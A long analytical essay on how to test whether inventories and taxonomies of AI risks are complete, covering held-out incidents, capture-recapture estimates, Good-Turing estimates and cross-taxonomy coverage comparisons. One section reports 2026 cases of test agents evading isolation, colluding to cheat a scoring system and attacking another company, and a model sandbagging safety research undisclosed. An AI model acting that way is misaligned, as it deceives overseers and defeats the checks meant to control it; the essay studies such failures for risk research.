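STPA can reveal a gap in the list of hazards that the analyst writes at the start. Every unsafe command has to lead to at least one hazard on that list. If she finds an important unsafe command that doesn't, Leveson and Thomas advise her to consider whether a hazard is missing. An analyst who worked only from the list would have no such prompt.

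The defence is weaker for taxonomies with broad leaves. An engineer who reads "Braking starts too late" knows which delay to measure, but "Unintended harm" applies to most of what an AI developer does, so it does not help anyone decide where to look first. One way to judge a leaf is to check whether reading its label changes what someone would examine first.

Even with a good leaf, the failures found depend on who is searching. A mechanic will find more under "ignition" than a passenger will. The car experiment also suggests that a diagram makes people, even experienced ones, less likely to think of whatever it leaves out. A team can guard against this by having some members list possible failures before they see the taxonomy. If a listed failure fits only under "other", or under a heading too broad to have prompted anyone to look for it there, the taxonomy needs another question at that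 point.

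## Testing an inventory against cases it was not built from

No proof can show that a compiled inventory has a category for every case, but anyone can test it by trying to place held-out cases, meaning cases not used to build its categories. If a long run of these cases needs no new category, the inventory has reached saturation. The strength of this evidence depends on where the cases came from and how easily a case can be placed in a category where it does not really belong.

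### Incidents that a search missed

Wang and colleagues tested their twelve failure modes in this way. They took incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for agents by the names of 98 products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. The searches returned 979 records, and 695 incidents remained after the team removed duplicates and out-of-scope cases.

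A search like this misses any incident that lacks the tag, has neither word in its title and involves an agent whose name is not on the list. If the missed incidents were unusual in other ways, the twelve modes might suit only the incidents that were easy to find. The team therefore drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records that its searches had not returned, and screened them by the same criteria. It found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fitted existing modes. The team concluded that the taxonomy was saturated even though the search was not exhaustive.

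The 23 incidents are 8.2% of the sample. At that rate the searches missed about 228 relevant incidents in the two collections and found roughly three-quarters of the total.

The same 23 incidents also put a limit on how many new modes might be missing. Suppose that a share *p* of the missed incidents needs a new mode. The chance that 23 incidents picked at random include none of these is (1 − *p*)²³, which falls to 5% when

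*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12.

So the 95% upper bound on the share of missed incidents needing a new mode is about 12%, or 27 of the 228. Even if one missed incident in twenty needed a new mode, a sample of 23 would include no such incident 31% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 held-out incidents that all fit existing modes, and the team would have to screen about 720 records to find that many.

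The study's own data allowed a larger test. The team developed its modes on 200 random incidents, over more than sixteen rounds of revision, and then applied them to all 695. The other 495 were therefore close to held-out cases. If none of them needed a new mode, the upper bound would drop to about 0.6%, so it would have been useful to know how many were hard to place.

All of these figures assume that a case can fail to fit, but Wang and colleagues' modes are broad. An incident can have several modes and has 1.6 on average. The most common mode, "boundary violation", would exclude few agent failures. It means that an agent did more, or reached further, than its user understood they had delegated, and it covers 261 incidents. These include an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, and a coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer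 who had rejected its code.

The team also placed the 23 incidents itself, and people who have just finished a set of categories have some reason to find that new cases fit. However, two of its members had separately coded 139 incidents and mostly agreed, which is good evidence that the definitions are clear to the people who wrote them. Their kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

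The held-out sample came from the same two collections as everything else, so it cannot test whether the inventory covers failures that appear in neither. Wang and colleagues expect the public record to favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and to miss most failures that companies catch internally or that nobody notices. They identify one probable gap, in which an agent might act for parties with conflicting interests, so that the person dealing with it does not know whose interests it is serving. None of the 695 incidents had this structure, and they consider it the case most likely to need a mode missing from their inventory.

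### Estimating what neither database holds

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not caught. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) describes how engineers use the same method to estimate the number of faults in products and software. Two inspectors examine the same items independently and compare what they found.

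Let the first inspector find *n*₁ faults and the second *n*₂, with *m* in common. If the second inspector is as likely to find the first one's faults as any others, then *m*/*n*₁ should be about *n*₂/*N*, where *N* is the true number of faults. Rearranging gives

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

The two incident databases can take the place of the inspectors. In a set of incidents with "agent" in the title, Wang and colleagues counted 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database. Six were in both, which makes 30 different incidents. The AI Incident Database has six of AIAAIC's 20, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of about 53 (20 × 16 / 6), and the two databases together are missing a little under half. Wang and colleagues used the small overlap only to argue that one database would not have been enough, and did not estimate a total. The estimate is fragile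 because the counts are so small. It would have been 80 with four shared incidents and 40 with eight.

A worse problem is that the databases are not independent, because both rely heavily on press reports. Suppose that 53 incidents got into the news and another 1,000 did not. If two databases picked independently from the news and recorded about 20 and 16 incidents, they would have about six in common. The formula would still give 53, because it estimates only how many incidents had a chance of reaching both databases. Even for incidents in the news, the estimate would be too low if a front-page story is likely to reach both databases and an obscure one neither, because this raises *m*.

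*The Agent Incident Registry* had the same problem with its 17 kinds of source. It merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, but warns that duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and were not a random sample. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 75 came first from a single website, and ten websites supplied about half.

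Mistakes in matching push the estimate in the opposite direction. If two databases describe one event so differently that nobody recognizes it as the same event, *m* is too small and the estimate is too high. Wang and colleagues' wider search may be an example. It found only 29 duplicates across the two databases among 979 records, from which the formula gives more than 7,000 candidate incidents, over seven times the 950 found. For the set with "agent" in the title, the estimate was less than twice the number found. Perhaps the wider search often retrieved an event from one database and missed its record in the other. Both estimates should be quoted with their assumptions.

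### Counting kinds of failure

Even a correct count of missing incidents would not show how many kinds of failure are missing. The unrecorded incidents might all be agents deleting files, which the twelve modes already cover, or one might be a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

An analyst could instead apply the formula to kinds of failure, counting those in each database and those in both. The estimate would mean little with categories as wide as Wang and colleagues'. If all twelve modes appeared in both databases, it would be 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which would suggest that none are missing. Narrower categories would be more informative, but common kinds of failure would appear in both databases and rare ones in neither, so the estimate would again be too low.

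The larger difficulty is defining what belongs in the total. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, discuss the same difficulty with large collections of facts such as Wikidata. They define recall as the share of the true statements on a subject that a collection contains, and point out that this share exists only if the full set is well defined. The member countries of the United Nations are a well-defined set, but Albert Einstein's hobbies are not, because it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count alongside playing the violin.

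Failure modes have no fixed number, because they can be divided broadly or finely. The claim that "this inventory covers 90% of failure modes" therefore has no meaning without a rule for what counts as one failure mode, such as Li and colleagues' safeguard rule.

### Reading the MIT Repository as a growth curve

Razniewski and colleagues mention another sign of completeness, that a collection stops growing even though people keep looking. The version history of the MIT AI Risk Repository can be read as showing this for its subdomains. Between August 2024 and December 2025, the repository added 948 entries from 31 more documents but only one subdomain, for risks from several AI systems interacting.

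The team does not merge repeated risks, so the number of entries was never going to level off, but its growth did slow. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary of the April 2025 update, gives the total at that time as 1,612. The nine documents added in December 2025 therefore brought a net 113 entries, or about 13 each, compared with 38 each for the 22 documents before them. Authors may be running out of new risks, but it is equally possible that these nine documents divide their subjects less finely.

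The number of subdomains hardly changed, possibly because the categories are nearly complete. The first 777 entries are no evidence for this, since the team revised its categories until those entries fitted, but the next 948 were held-out cases from varied sources. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists papers on robots and on AI systems that carry out scientific research among the December 2025 additions, and neither subject led to a new subdomain. This is fairly good evidence that the 24 subdomains cover the subjects that appear in lists of AI risks.

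The other explanation is that the categories are broad enough to fit any case. "Lack of capability or robustness", for example, covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", which describes almost any malfunction. The taxonomy has no residual category, so a coder has to choose one of the subdomains even for harm to animals.

The one new subdomain does not represent a new risk either, because the older headings already included *TASRA*'s entries on interacting systems.

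The curve may also be flat partly because the MIT AI Risk Initiative had limited time to revise its categories. In December 2024 it described a major update, which "could involve adding or removing categories of risk", as a stretch goal for 2025.

The evidence that the headings are broad seems stronger than the evidence that they are complete, though they could be both. Counting documents instead of entries also weakens the case for completeness, because entries from the same document are not independent. One of the 31 documents led to a new subdomain. Even if the 31 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as one in seven.

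Two experiments could help separate the explanations. In the first, outside coders could sort new entries with a "none of these" option, to see how often they use it and whether they agree on the rest. In the second, they could sort real entries mixed with decoys, made by taking a list of hazards from another field, such as medicines, and replacing "drug" with "AI system". If the coders placed the decoys as easily as the real risks, the fit between real risks and the categories would be only weak evidence that the taxonomy is good.

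### The chance that the next case is new

A method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how likely the next case is to belong to a kind that nobody has recorded yet. It needs only two numbers, the number of cases so far, *n*, and the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, *f*₁:

P(next case is a new kind) ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

If a recorded case picked at random had arrived last, it would have been of a new kind only if no other case shared its kind. This is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* cases, which is why the method works.

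Suppose the pharmacy with the chatbot has a log of 200 harmful conversations. An analyst sorts them by the safeguard that would have prevented each one, and nine kinds of failure occur only once. The chance that the next harmful conversation will be of a new kind is about 9/200, or 4.5%. Her manager sorts the same log into "wrong answer" and "right answer, harmful result". Both groups contain dozens of conversations, so *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new kind. The next failure will fit one of his two groups, but knowing that doesn't tell him whether the pharmacy has a safeguard for it.

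Existing inventories are in the same position as the manager. The smallest of Wang and colleagues' twelve modes contains 38 incidents, so the estimate for their taxonomy is zero. That result was almost inevitable because the team made the modes by grouping similar incidents. Slattery and colleagues found even AI welfare, one of the rarest subdomains in the MIT Repository, in two documents.

A useful estimate for AI failures would need better data:

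- Each record has one specific failure mode, assigned by a rule that somebody wrote down before looking at the records.
- Somebody has merged all the reports of the same event.
- The records are independent of one another. If one list copies an obscure risk from another, a kind that occurred once seems to have occurred twice, and the estimate falls.
- The next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

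The last condition is the hardest to meet because developers keep replacing their models, and a log of last year's chatbot failures is at best a rough guide to what will go wrong with this year's agents.

Even with ideal data, the estimate does not show how many kinds of failure remain unseen. A 4.5% chance of seeing a new kind might come from one fairly common kind or from hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate also does not account for severity, and a kind of failure that has never happened may matter more to someone worried about catastrophes than all the kinds in the log.

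### Two events from 2026

Events that happen after an inventory's categories are fixed can be used to test it. The MIT team fixed its current categories in December 2025, so it could not have adjusted them to fit events in 2026. Two of those events make a small test. For each, an analyst can ask whether it fits a category and whether anyone had already named the specific failure mode.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also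 worked together for days to get the test's scoring system to accept cheating.

The break-in fits at least four of the 24 subdomains, though none of them perfectly.

| Subdomain | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | The description includes "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task as intended | It does not mention agents working together |
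| Multi-agent risks | It includes collusion and new security vulnerabilities | It does not mention cheating on tests |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | It includes skill at cyberattacks | It concerns what a system is able to do, more than what it did |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | The agents attacked a company's computers | The description begins "using AI systems", which suggests a human attacker |

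A coder would have to choose one of these, and readers who looked under the other three would not find the event. In the Causal Taxonomy, the event seems to belong under "AI, intentional, before deployment", the nearly empty cell, because these agents attacked on purpose while still in a test.

Whether anyone had named the failure mode depends on how specifically one words it. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) had already named "AI agents collude". It lists collusion as one of three main failure modes, and security problems among the factors that contribute to them. But none of the 24 subdomain descriptions comes close to "agents under test get around their isolation, cooperate to cheat, and attack another company".

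The second wording fits Li and colleagues' safeguard rule better. Pricing programs that keep prices high are a familiar example of collusion, but a regulator who monitored prices to detect collusion would never have noticed the message board. The inventory had listed the elements of the break-in, but OpenAI could not have learned from that list which safeguard was missing.

The other event was less dramatic. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks, and had not disclosed this. This fits "AI pursuing its own goals", whose description includes deception. But a coder who saw only one piece of the poor work would probably file it under "lack of capability or robustness", because the pattern appears only when somebody compares the model's work across many tasks.

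Safety researchers already had a name for this specific failure mode. They used "sandbagging" for an AI that deliberately performs below its ability, and had worried that a model might do this when asked to help with safety research. None of the 24 subdomain descriptions mentions it. A team that used the subdomains as a checklist would have had to think of it on its own, although a search of the 1,725 entries might have found a closer match.

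Wang and colleagues took their copy of the incident databases on June 17, 2026, so both events are held-out cases for their taxonomy too. The break-in would be a "boundary violation", like the lightened headshot. The poor safety research would probably fall under "failure goes undetected", the mode that includes a consultancy's report with invented references. The team defined its modes by observable evidence, not intentions, so the taxonomy groups a model that underperforms on purpose with one that makes an honest mistake. That rule is sensible for coding news reports, but the two problems need different remedies.

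Both events fitted both taxonomies, but two cases are very weak statistical evidence. The same calculation as before gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the share of new events that would not fit. The two events are also not a random sample, since both are well known.

A serious version of the test would use every incident that a database adds after the freeze date. The coders would not have helped build the inventory, and they could answer "none of these". Before they saw any incidents, someone would list the specific failure modes that the inventory names, so that nobody could decide afterwards that a vague phrase had covered a new incident.

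## What comparisons between taxonomies have exposed

A team with no new incidents to test its taxonomy on can compare it with other taxonomies. If nine classifications of AI risk have a category for environmental damage and a tenth has none, the tenth may have a gap. This comparison takes little work because it needs only published categories, but the gaps an analyst finds depend heavily on whose categories they start from.

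### Full match, partial match, no match

An analyst makes a coverage comparison in four steps:

1. Choose a reference set, meaning the categories to look for. This is usually the analyst's own taxonomy.
2. Choose the other taxonomies to look in.
3. Mark each reference category in each taxonomy. It has a full match if some category directly represents it, a partial match if some category covers only part of it, and otherwise no match.
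4. Ask a second person to repeat the marking without seeing the first set of marks, and settle the differences.

Each "no match" in the resulting table is a possible gap. The fourth step matters because careful people can easily disagree about what counts as "part of it".

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, made a simpler table of this kind, with only ticks and blanks. More than 25 volunteers had built a taxonomy that the general public could use, starting from existing taxonomies and the roughly 1,500 incidents then in the AIAAIC repository. They tested drafts by labelling 39 incidents over nine rounds, and rewrote definitions where people had chosen different labels. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. They then looked for the nine types in eight other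 taxonomies.

Of the 72 cells, 46 have a tick. Seven of the eight taxonomies have a tick for psychological harm, but only three have one for environmental harm.

In the comparison by Abercrombie and colleagues, *TASRA* has ticks for psychological, financial, societal and political harm but blanks for physical and environmental harm. The blanks are odd because the paper covers risks up to human extinction, and its examples include explosive-carrying drones and the production web. *TASRA* has no heading for physical harm because it sorts cases by who was responsible and what they expected, so people can be killed in any of its six types of risk. Abercrombie and colleagues give no rule for when a taxonomy gets a tick, and another analyst might well have ticked physical and environmental harm too.

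Anyone who looks for kinds of harm in a taxonomy of causes will find blanks like these, because the two taxonomies sort risks by different criteria.

### Eight subdomains out of 24

Slattery and colleagues made a much larger comparison, checking the Repository's own sources against the 24 subdomains of the MIT Domain Taxonomy. The sources cover eight subdomains on average. The narrowest covers one and the broadest covers 20, so none covers all 24.

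Coverage is also uneven. More than 75% of the documents discuss AI system safety, and about as many discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% (about five documents) discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% (two documents) discuss the welfare and rights of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues suggest that future taxonomies should include both.

Two features of the method lower the average. First, it includes sources that never aimed to be broad. Coghlan and Parker's paper, for example, is about harm to animals, and the MIT team filed it under a single subdomain, the lowest count in the range. Second, the team filed each entry under only one subdomain, even when the entry described several kinds of harm. A source that lists six broad risks without subdividing them can therefore cover at most six of the 24 subdomains. The average of eight is better evidence of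 the headings in a typical list than of the risks its authors had considered.

A comparison cannot show that a taxonomy omits a risk if the reference set omits it too. Multi-agent risk is an example. *TASRA*'s first type pointed to interacting systems in 2023, but the MIT taxonomy had no subdomain for them until 2025. A table based on the 23 subdomains of 2024 would have had no row for this risk, so it could not have shown which taxonomies left it out. The 7% figure is probably too low for a related reason: the team had filed *TASRA*'s entries under older headings.

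### 8,356 scenarios and 233 real cases

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, by Gabriele La Malfa and colleagues, combines a coverage comparison with a new taxonomy of the risks that AI agents bring to particular jobs. The team had a language model invent the cases because they did not want to rely on incident records alone, which rarely capture harms such as a slow loss of professional skill.

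They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 jobs in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. One example is diagnosing conditions that could quickly become dangerous, a task for acute care nurses. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write up to five scenarios for each task in which an AI agent causes harm. They prompted the model to consider the agent's own faults, the way people work with it, and the wider effects on organizations and society. The model also labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent replaced or assisted the worker.

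This produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers from ten of the jobs each rated ten scenarios about their own work, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. A second language model rated the whole set and gave an average of 4.81. The two disagreed most about novelty. The workers gave an average of 3.00 for rarity and the model gave 1.28, a difference La Malfa and colleagues attribute to the model's training text having contained similar patterns.

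The team then added 233 real cases: 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents. They extended an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks until it covered all the cases, much as the MIT team had done with Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy. The result has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

The largest category, with 31% of the generated scenarios, is "erroneous actions", in which an agent misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. "Capability erosion" is second, with 21%. In 97% of those scenarios, the agent was assisting a worker, who gradually stopped checking its output. Financial losses and operational failures came mostly from agents that had replaced the worker. La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares describe their scenarios, not how often such harms occur at work.

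One category, "geopolitical and security risks", contains none of the 8,356 generated scenarios. It exists only because some of the 233 real cases belong in it. Generating more scenarios the same way would hardly have helped. If the scenarios are treated as independent draws, the 95% upper bound on the share that would fall in this category is about one in 2,800. The most likely explanation is that the model was asked what could go wrong with work such as a nurse's diagnosis or a manager's review, and that question seldom leads to scenarios about relations between states.

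### Ten classifications with no room for operational failure

La Malfa and colleagues next looked for their 15 categories in ten established classifications. They followed Abercrombie and colleagues' approach but graded each match as full, partial or absent. The ten classifications included *TASRA*, the MIT Repository and Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks.

| Category | Result in the ten classifications |
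|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Full match in nine |
| Physical risks | Full match in seven |
| Societal functioning risks | Full match in seven |
| Psychological and social risks | Full match in six |
| Erroneous actions | Full match in two |
| Manipulative behaviour by agents | Full match in two |
| Defective outputs | No match in six |
| Strategic failures | No full match, and no match at all in seven |
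| Operational failures | No full match, and no match at all in eight |

The last two rows are the most striking, because a company would surely call it a risk if its ordering system stopped working. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that earlier classifications were not designed for what happens when agents enter a workplace.

The finding seems right about most of the ten taxonomies, but it depends on which ten La Malfa and colleagues chose. They took seven from Abercrombie and colleagues' table and added three newer ones, but left out Abercrombie and colleagues' own taxonomy. That taxonomy has a type called "Financial and Business", which covers harm to individuals' finances and "strategic, operational, legal or financial harm to a business". By La Malfa and colleagues' rules, this is at least a partial match for both of the missing categories, and arguably a full one, so including the taxonomy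 might have changed the headline result.

In the row for erroneous actions, La Malfa and colleagues found two full matches. Elsewhere, the risk appeared only as the general inaccuracy of models, which they count as less than a full match because it doesn't separate a wrong interpretation from a wrong recommendation. An engineer may need that distinction, but a classification that puts both under "inaccurate" still covers them, only in less detail.

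The team also asked 26 workers to sort scenarios it had held back when building its taxonomy. Each worker classified five scenarios using three taxonomies in random order: La Malfa and colleagues' own, the generative AI taxonomy they had extended, and the older version of the MIT domains, with 23 subdomains. Workers could choose "no good fit" if they found no suitable category.

The workers found a category 97.7% of the time with the new taxonomy, 96.2% with the generative AI taxonomy and 96.9% with the MIT domains. They made 130 classifications with each, so the new taxonomy led by only one or two classifications. All three did about equally well in the weakest sense of "complete", that every case fits some category.

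The taxonomies differed in how informative their classifications were. Of the classifications made with the seven MIT domains, 52% went into one, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A family doctor who took part observed that, for a wrongly prescribed drug, the MIT category emphasized the technical failure, while the new taxonomy emphasized the danger to the patient. La Malfa and colleagues left the MIT domains out of their head-to-head comparison because a single catch-all category had made them look easy to use. In that comparison, workers preferred the new taxonomy 54 times and the older generative AI taxonomy 30 times, and had no preference 46 times.

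The 52% is a good reason for caution about using the seven domains as headings in a risk register. It is less fair as a comparison between the taxonomies, because one has seven broad categories and the other has 15 narrower ones. La Malfa and colleagues group their 15 categories under four themes, and the largest, "agent execution risks", holds 43% of their generated scenarios. The two taxonomies might look much more alike if they were compared at a similar level of detail.

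### What developers, researchers and news reports leave out

A comparison can also measure how much attention each category gets from each kind of source, as *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) did for AI developers, researchers and incident records.

The team took the developers' view of risks from model cards, the documents that describe AI models on Hugging Face. In July 2024 there were 461,181 cards, and 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, and most were the website's unfilled template. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times. After removing repetitions, the team had a catalog of 2,863 different risks.

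They took the researchers' view from the 967 entries in their downloaded copy of the MIT Repository, and actual harm from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They sorted all three by the seven MIT domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
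| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mainly describe risks they can observe while testing a model, such as biased outputs or a limit on how much text it can handle. They seldom mention how a hostile person might misuse it. The model card for one video model lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which is true but wouldn't help anyone prevent the deepfake scams found in the incident database. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents.

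Incident records have the opposite weakness. They contain little about inequality, concentrated power or overreliance on AI, which researchers discuss more often. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' interest as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. Their scarcity in incident records is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

Rao and colleagues also conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, the gap between developers (4%) and incidents (22%) is hard to explain away. The evidence about researchers is weaker. Their share for malicious use is only five percentage points below that of the incidents, and part of the difference may come from the coding, because people classified the MIT entries while the language model GPT-4o classified the incidents. When Rao and colleagues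 tried GPT-4o on the MIT entries, it classified as malicious use 32 entries that people had filed elsewhere, about 3% of the Repository. If GPT-4o had coded both sources, the gap might have been much smaller.

The developers' figures are also flawed, because they count every repetition. Only 3,588 of the 37,401 mentions were distinct, even before the final clean-up. Many developers adapt somebody else's model and keep its risk section, so one person's paragraph can be counted thousands of times.

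Percentages also can't show that a source omits anything. Fraud could take up 2% of a long list that describes it very thoroughly.

The choice of reference taxonomy also affects the results. Rao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a taxonomy from Google DeepMind that has no category for a system's own failures. Some of the developers' risks did not clearly fit any category and were placed under "representation and toxicity", which grew to more than 62% of the catalog. Under the MIT domains, the nearest category had 44%, and failures and limitations had another 37%. A reader who saw only the DeepMind results would think that developers have little concern about whether their models work.

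### Two research fields with different lists

Some gaps in published taxonomies may come from a division between researchers who study AI ethics and those who study AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the two fields' research. It used 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

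The study uses a separate taxonomy of risks for each field instead of a single reference set, with 60 detailed categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One author labelled every paper twice, first with its own field's categories and then with both sets combined. The second round could therefore link an ethics paper to a safety risk, or a safety paper to an ethics risk.

Several concerns appeared almost entirely in one field. Only ethics papers dealt much with people who have no way to challenge an automated decision, software that manages workers, or data collected without consent. Safety papers were nearly alone in covering AI systems that tamper with their own reward signals, models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer, and collusion among several agents. An inventory compiled from only one field's research could easily have missed concerns found in the other,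 such as multi-agent risk or loan applicants who cannot appeal a refusal.

The fields also share at least seven concerns, including malicious use, weak governance, misleading benchmarks and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their outputs. But they tend to approach the last concern differently. Ethics researchers often ask whether a person affected by a decision gets an explanation she can act on. Safety researchers more often ask whether engineers understand a model's internal workings well enough to monitor and control it. A bank could give loan applicants useful explanations without having that understanding of its model, or have the understanding without giving the explanations. A coverage table would probably count "lack of interpretability" as a full match between the two fields, which would hide the fact that each gives less attention to the other's question.

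Papers in each field seldom discuss the other. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of all the papers as "disengaged", meaning they don't discuss the other field's positions in any depth or connect its concerns to their own.

That figure came from a language model's scores, which at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own (kappa 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements, so the later values are not an independent check. One person labelled the risks from titles and abstracts, and would have missed any that a paper discussed only in its body. A specialist paper about facial recognition need not discuss runaway AI, but the division becomes a problem when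 somebody builds a general taxonomy from only one side of it.

### A thousand laws and policies

Governments' priorities can be compared with a taxonomy in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps an archive of laws, regulations and standards about AI. With the MIT AI Risk Initiative, CSET had a language model rate how well more than 1,000 of these documents covered each of the 24 MIT subdomains. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reported the results in April 2026.

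According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often cover attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentrated power and environmental harm.

The high position of governance failure is doubtful because the MIT team found that the model tended to give too much credit whenever a document used the language of governance, as nearly every law does. The model's results have also had little checking so far. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with more than 950 documents that tested five language models against human reviewers, but CSET reports that the test used only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation study as still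 under way.

Two of the five neglected risks may also have more law behind them than the ranking suggests. The archive holds documents that deal directly with AI, most of them American. Competition law can restrain an AI company that becomes too powerful, and environmental law can restrain a data centre, but the archive would not include a statute that never mentions AI. This explanation works less well for multi-agent risks, because few older laws could have been written with interacting AI systems in mind. For those risks, the MIT team's suggestion that coverage partly reflects how long a subject has been under discussion is more plausible.

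The scoring rule can affect the results as much as the choice of documents. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* (2026) scores 21 prominent laws, frameworks and declarations against 29 kinds of risk, on a scale from 0 to 3. It counts only what a document requires, so a statement in a preamble earns 1 at most. One of the 21 is the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding 2023 statement of governments' shared concerns about AI. It was bound to get a low score under this rule, however many risks it names. A model that gives credit for mentioning a risk would score the same text much higher. Both results could be correct, because the higher score would reflect which risks governments discuss rather than what they require people to do.

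### When a missing category is a gap

An analyst can check for other explanations before calling a "no match" a gap. The taxonomy may exclude the risk from its scope, use another name for it, include it in a broader category, or sort cases by a different question. *TASRA* has no heading for physical harm because it sorts cases by a different question, so the missing heading doesn't need fixing.

The MIT taxonomy of 2024 does worse on the same check. Its scope included risks from interacting AI systems, but *TASRA*'s entries were under older headings where someone worried about colluding agents would have had no reason to look, so adding a subdomain was the right fix.

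It also helps to run the comparison in both directions, because the taxonomy that supplies the reference set always covers every category. Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy got nine ticks out of nine in their own table. A table that checked La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy for the 24 MIT subdomains would have blanks. Privacy, AI welfare and races between developers do not appear in any of the taxonomy's 15 category names, though some may be among its 44 subcategories and others may be outside the scope of a taxonomy about workplaces. A reader who saw only that table might conclude that the newer taxonomy was the incomplete one.

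Adding taxonomies to the table makes it less likely that a known risk goes unnoticed, but each one helps less than it would if the lists were independent. Lists borrow from one another, so when ten taxonomies omit the same risk, they may all be repeating a single omission.

Comparing taxonomies can reveal a gap in one only if another covers it, so a risk missing from all of them stays hidden however many are compared. La Malfa and colleagues' geopolitical category came from incident reports, after thousands of generated scenarios had failed to produce it.

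## Using a derived taxonomy and a compiled inventory together

Someone looking for failure modes that existing lists omit can use a derived tree to decide where to look, and a compiled inventory to see what people have already found there.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Fix the scope. Write down which systems count, whose harm counts and on what scale.
2. Derive a coarse tree or grid. Half a dozen leaves are enough at first, because every extra question is another chance to answer wrongly.
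3. Place inventory entries on the leaves. If an entry's wording doesn't settle where it goes, write down the assumption that did.
4. Examine the empty leaves, which may be impossible, trivial or overlooked, and split the crowded ones by a question that separates cases needing different safeguards.
5. Write a concrete scenario for each suspected gap.
6. Search the literature before calling the scenario new.
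7. Record what would reopen the list, and who has to reopen it.

Step 5 takes the most work. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a model for it from American insurers, who have to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. One official scenario specifies a street corner in Atlanta, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in a parked car, and the speed and direction of the wind. That is enough detail for an insurer to work out which of its customers would be downwind.

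Carpenter and colleagues recommend that the people who write scenarios work independently of those who estimate probabilities. They support this with a mathematical model, not a trial, but the advice is sensible because a writer who must also defend a probability will be tempted to leave out scenarios that sound silly.

### Ten entries and six leaves

This worked example uses *TASRA*'s scope (harm to a whole society) and takes its six types as the leaves. The table shows where ten entries fall. Entries in quotation marks are names from the MIT database, and the others paraphrase categories from lists that the MIT team used as sources.

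| Entry | Scenario assumed | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion among AI agents | Rival shops' pricing programs learn to keep food prices high | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" | A developer tests its chatbot for leaks, finds hardly any and releases it, and it reveals thousands of patients' details | 3. Worse than expected (disputed) |
| Toxic output | A developer expects its chatbot to abuse many teenagers and releases it anyway | 4. Willful indifference |
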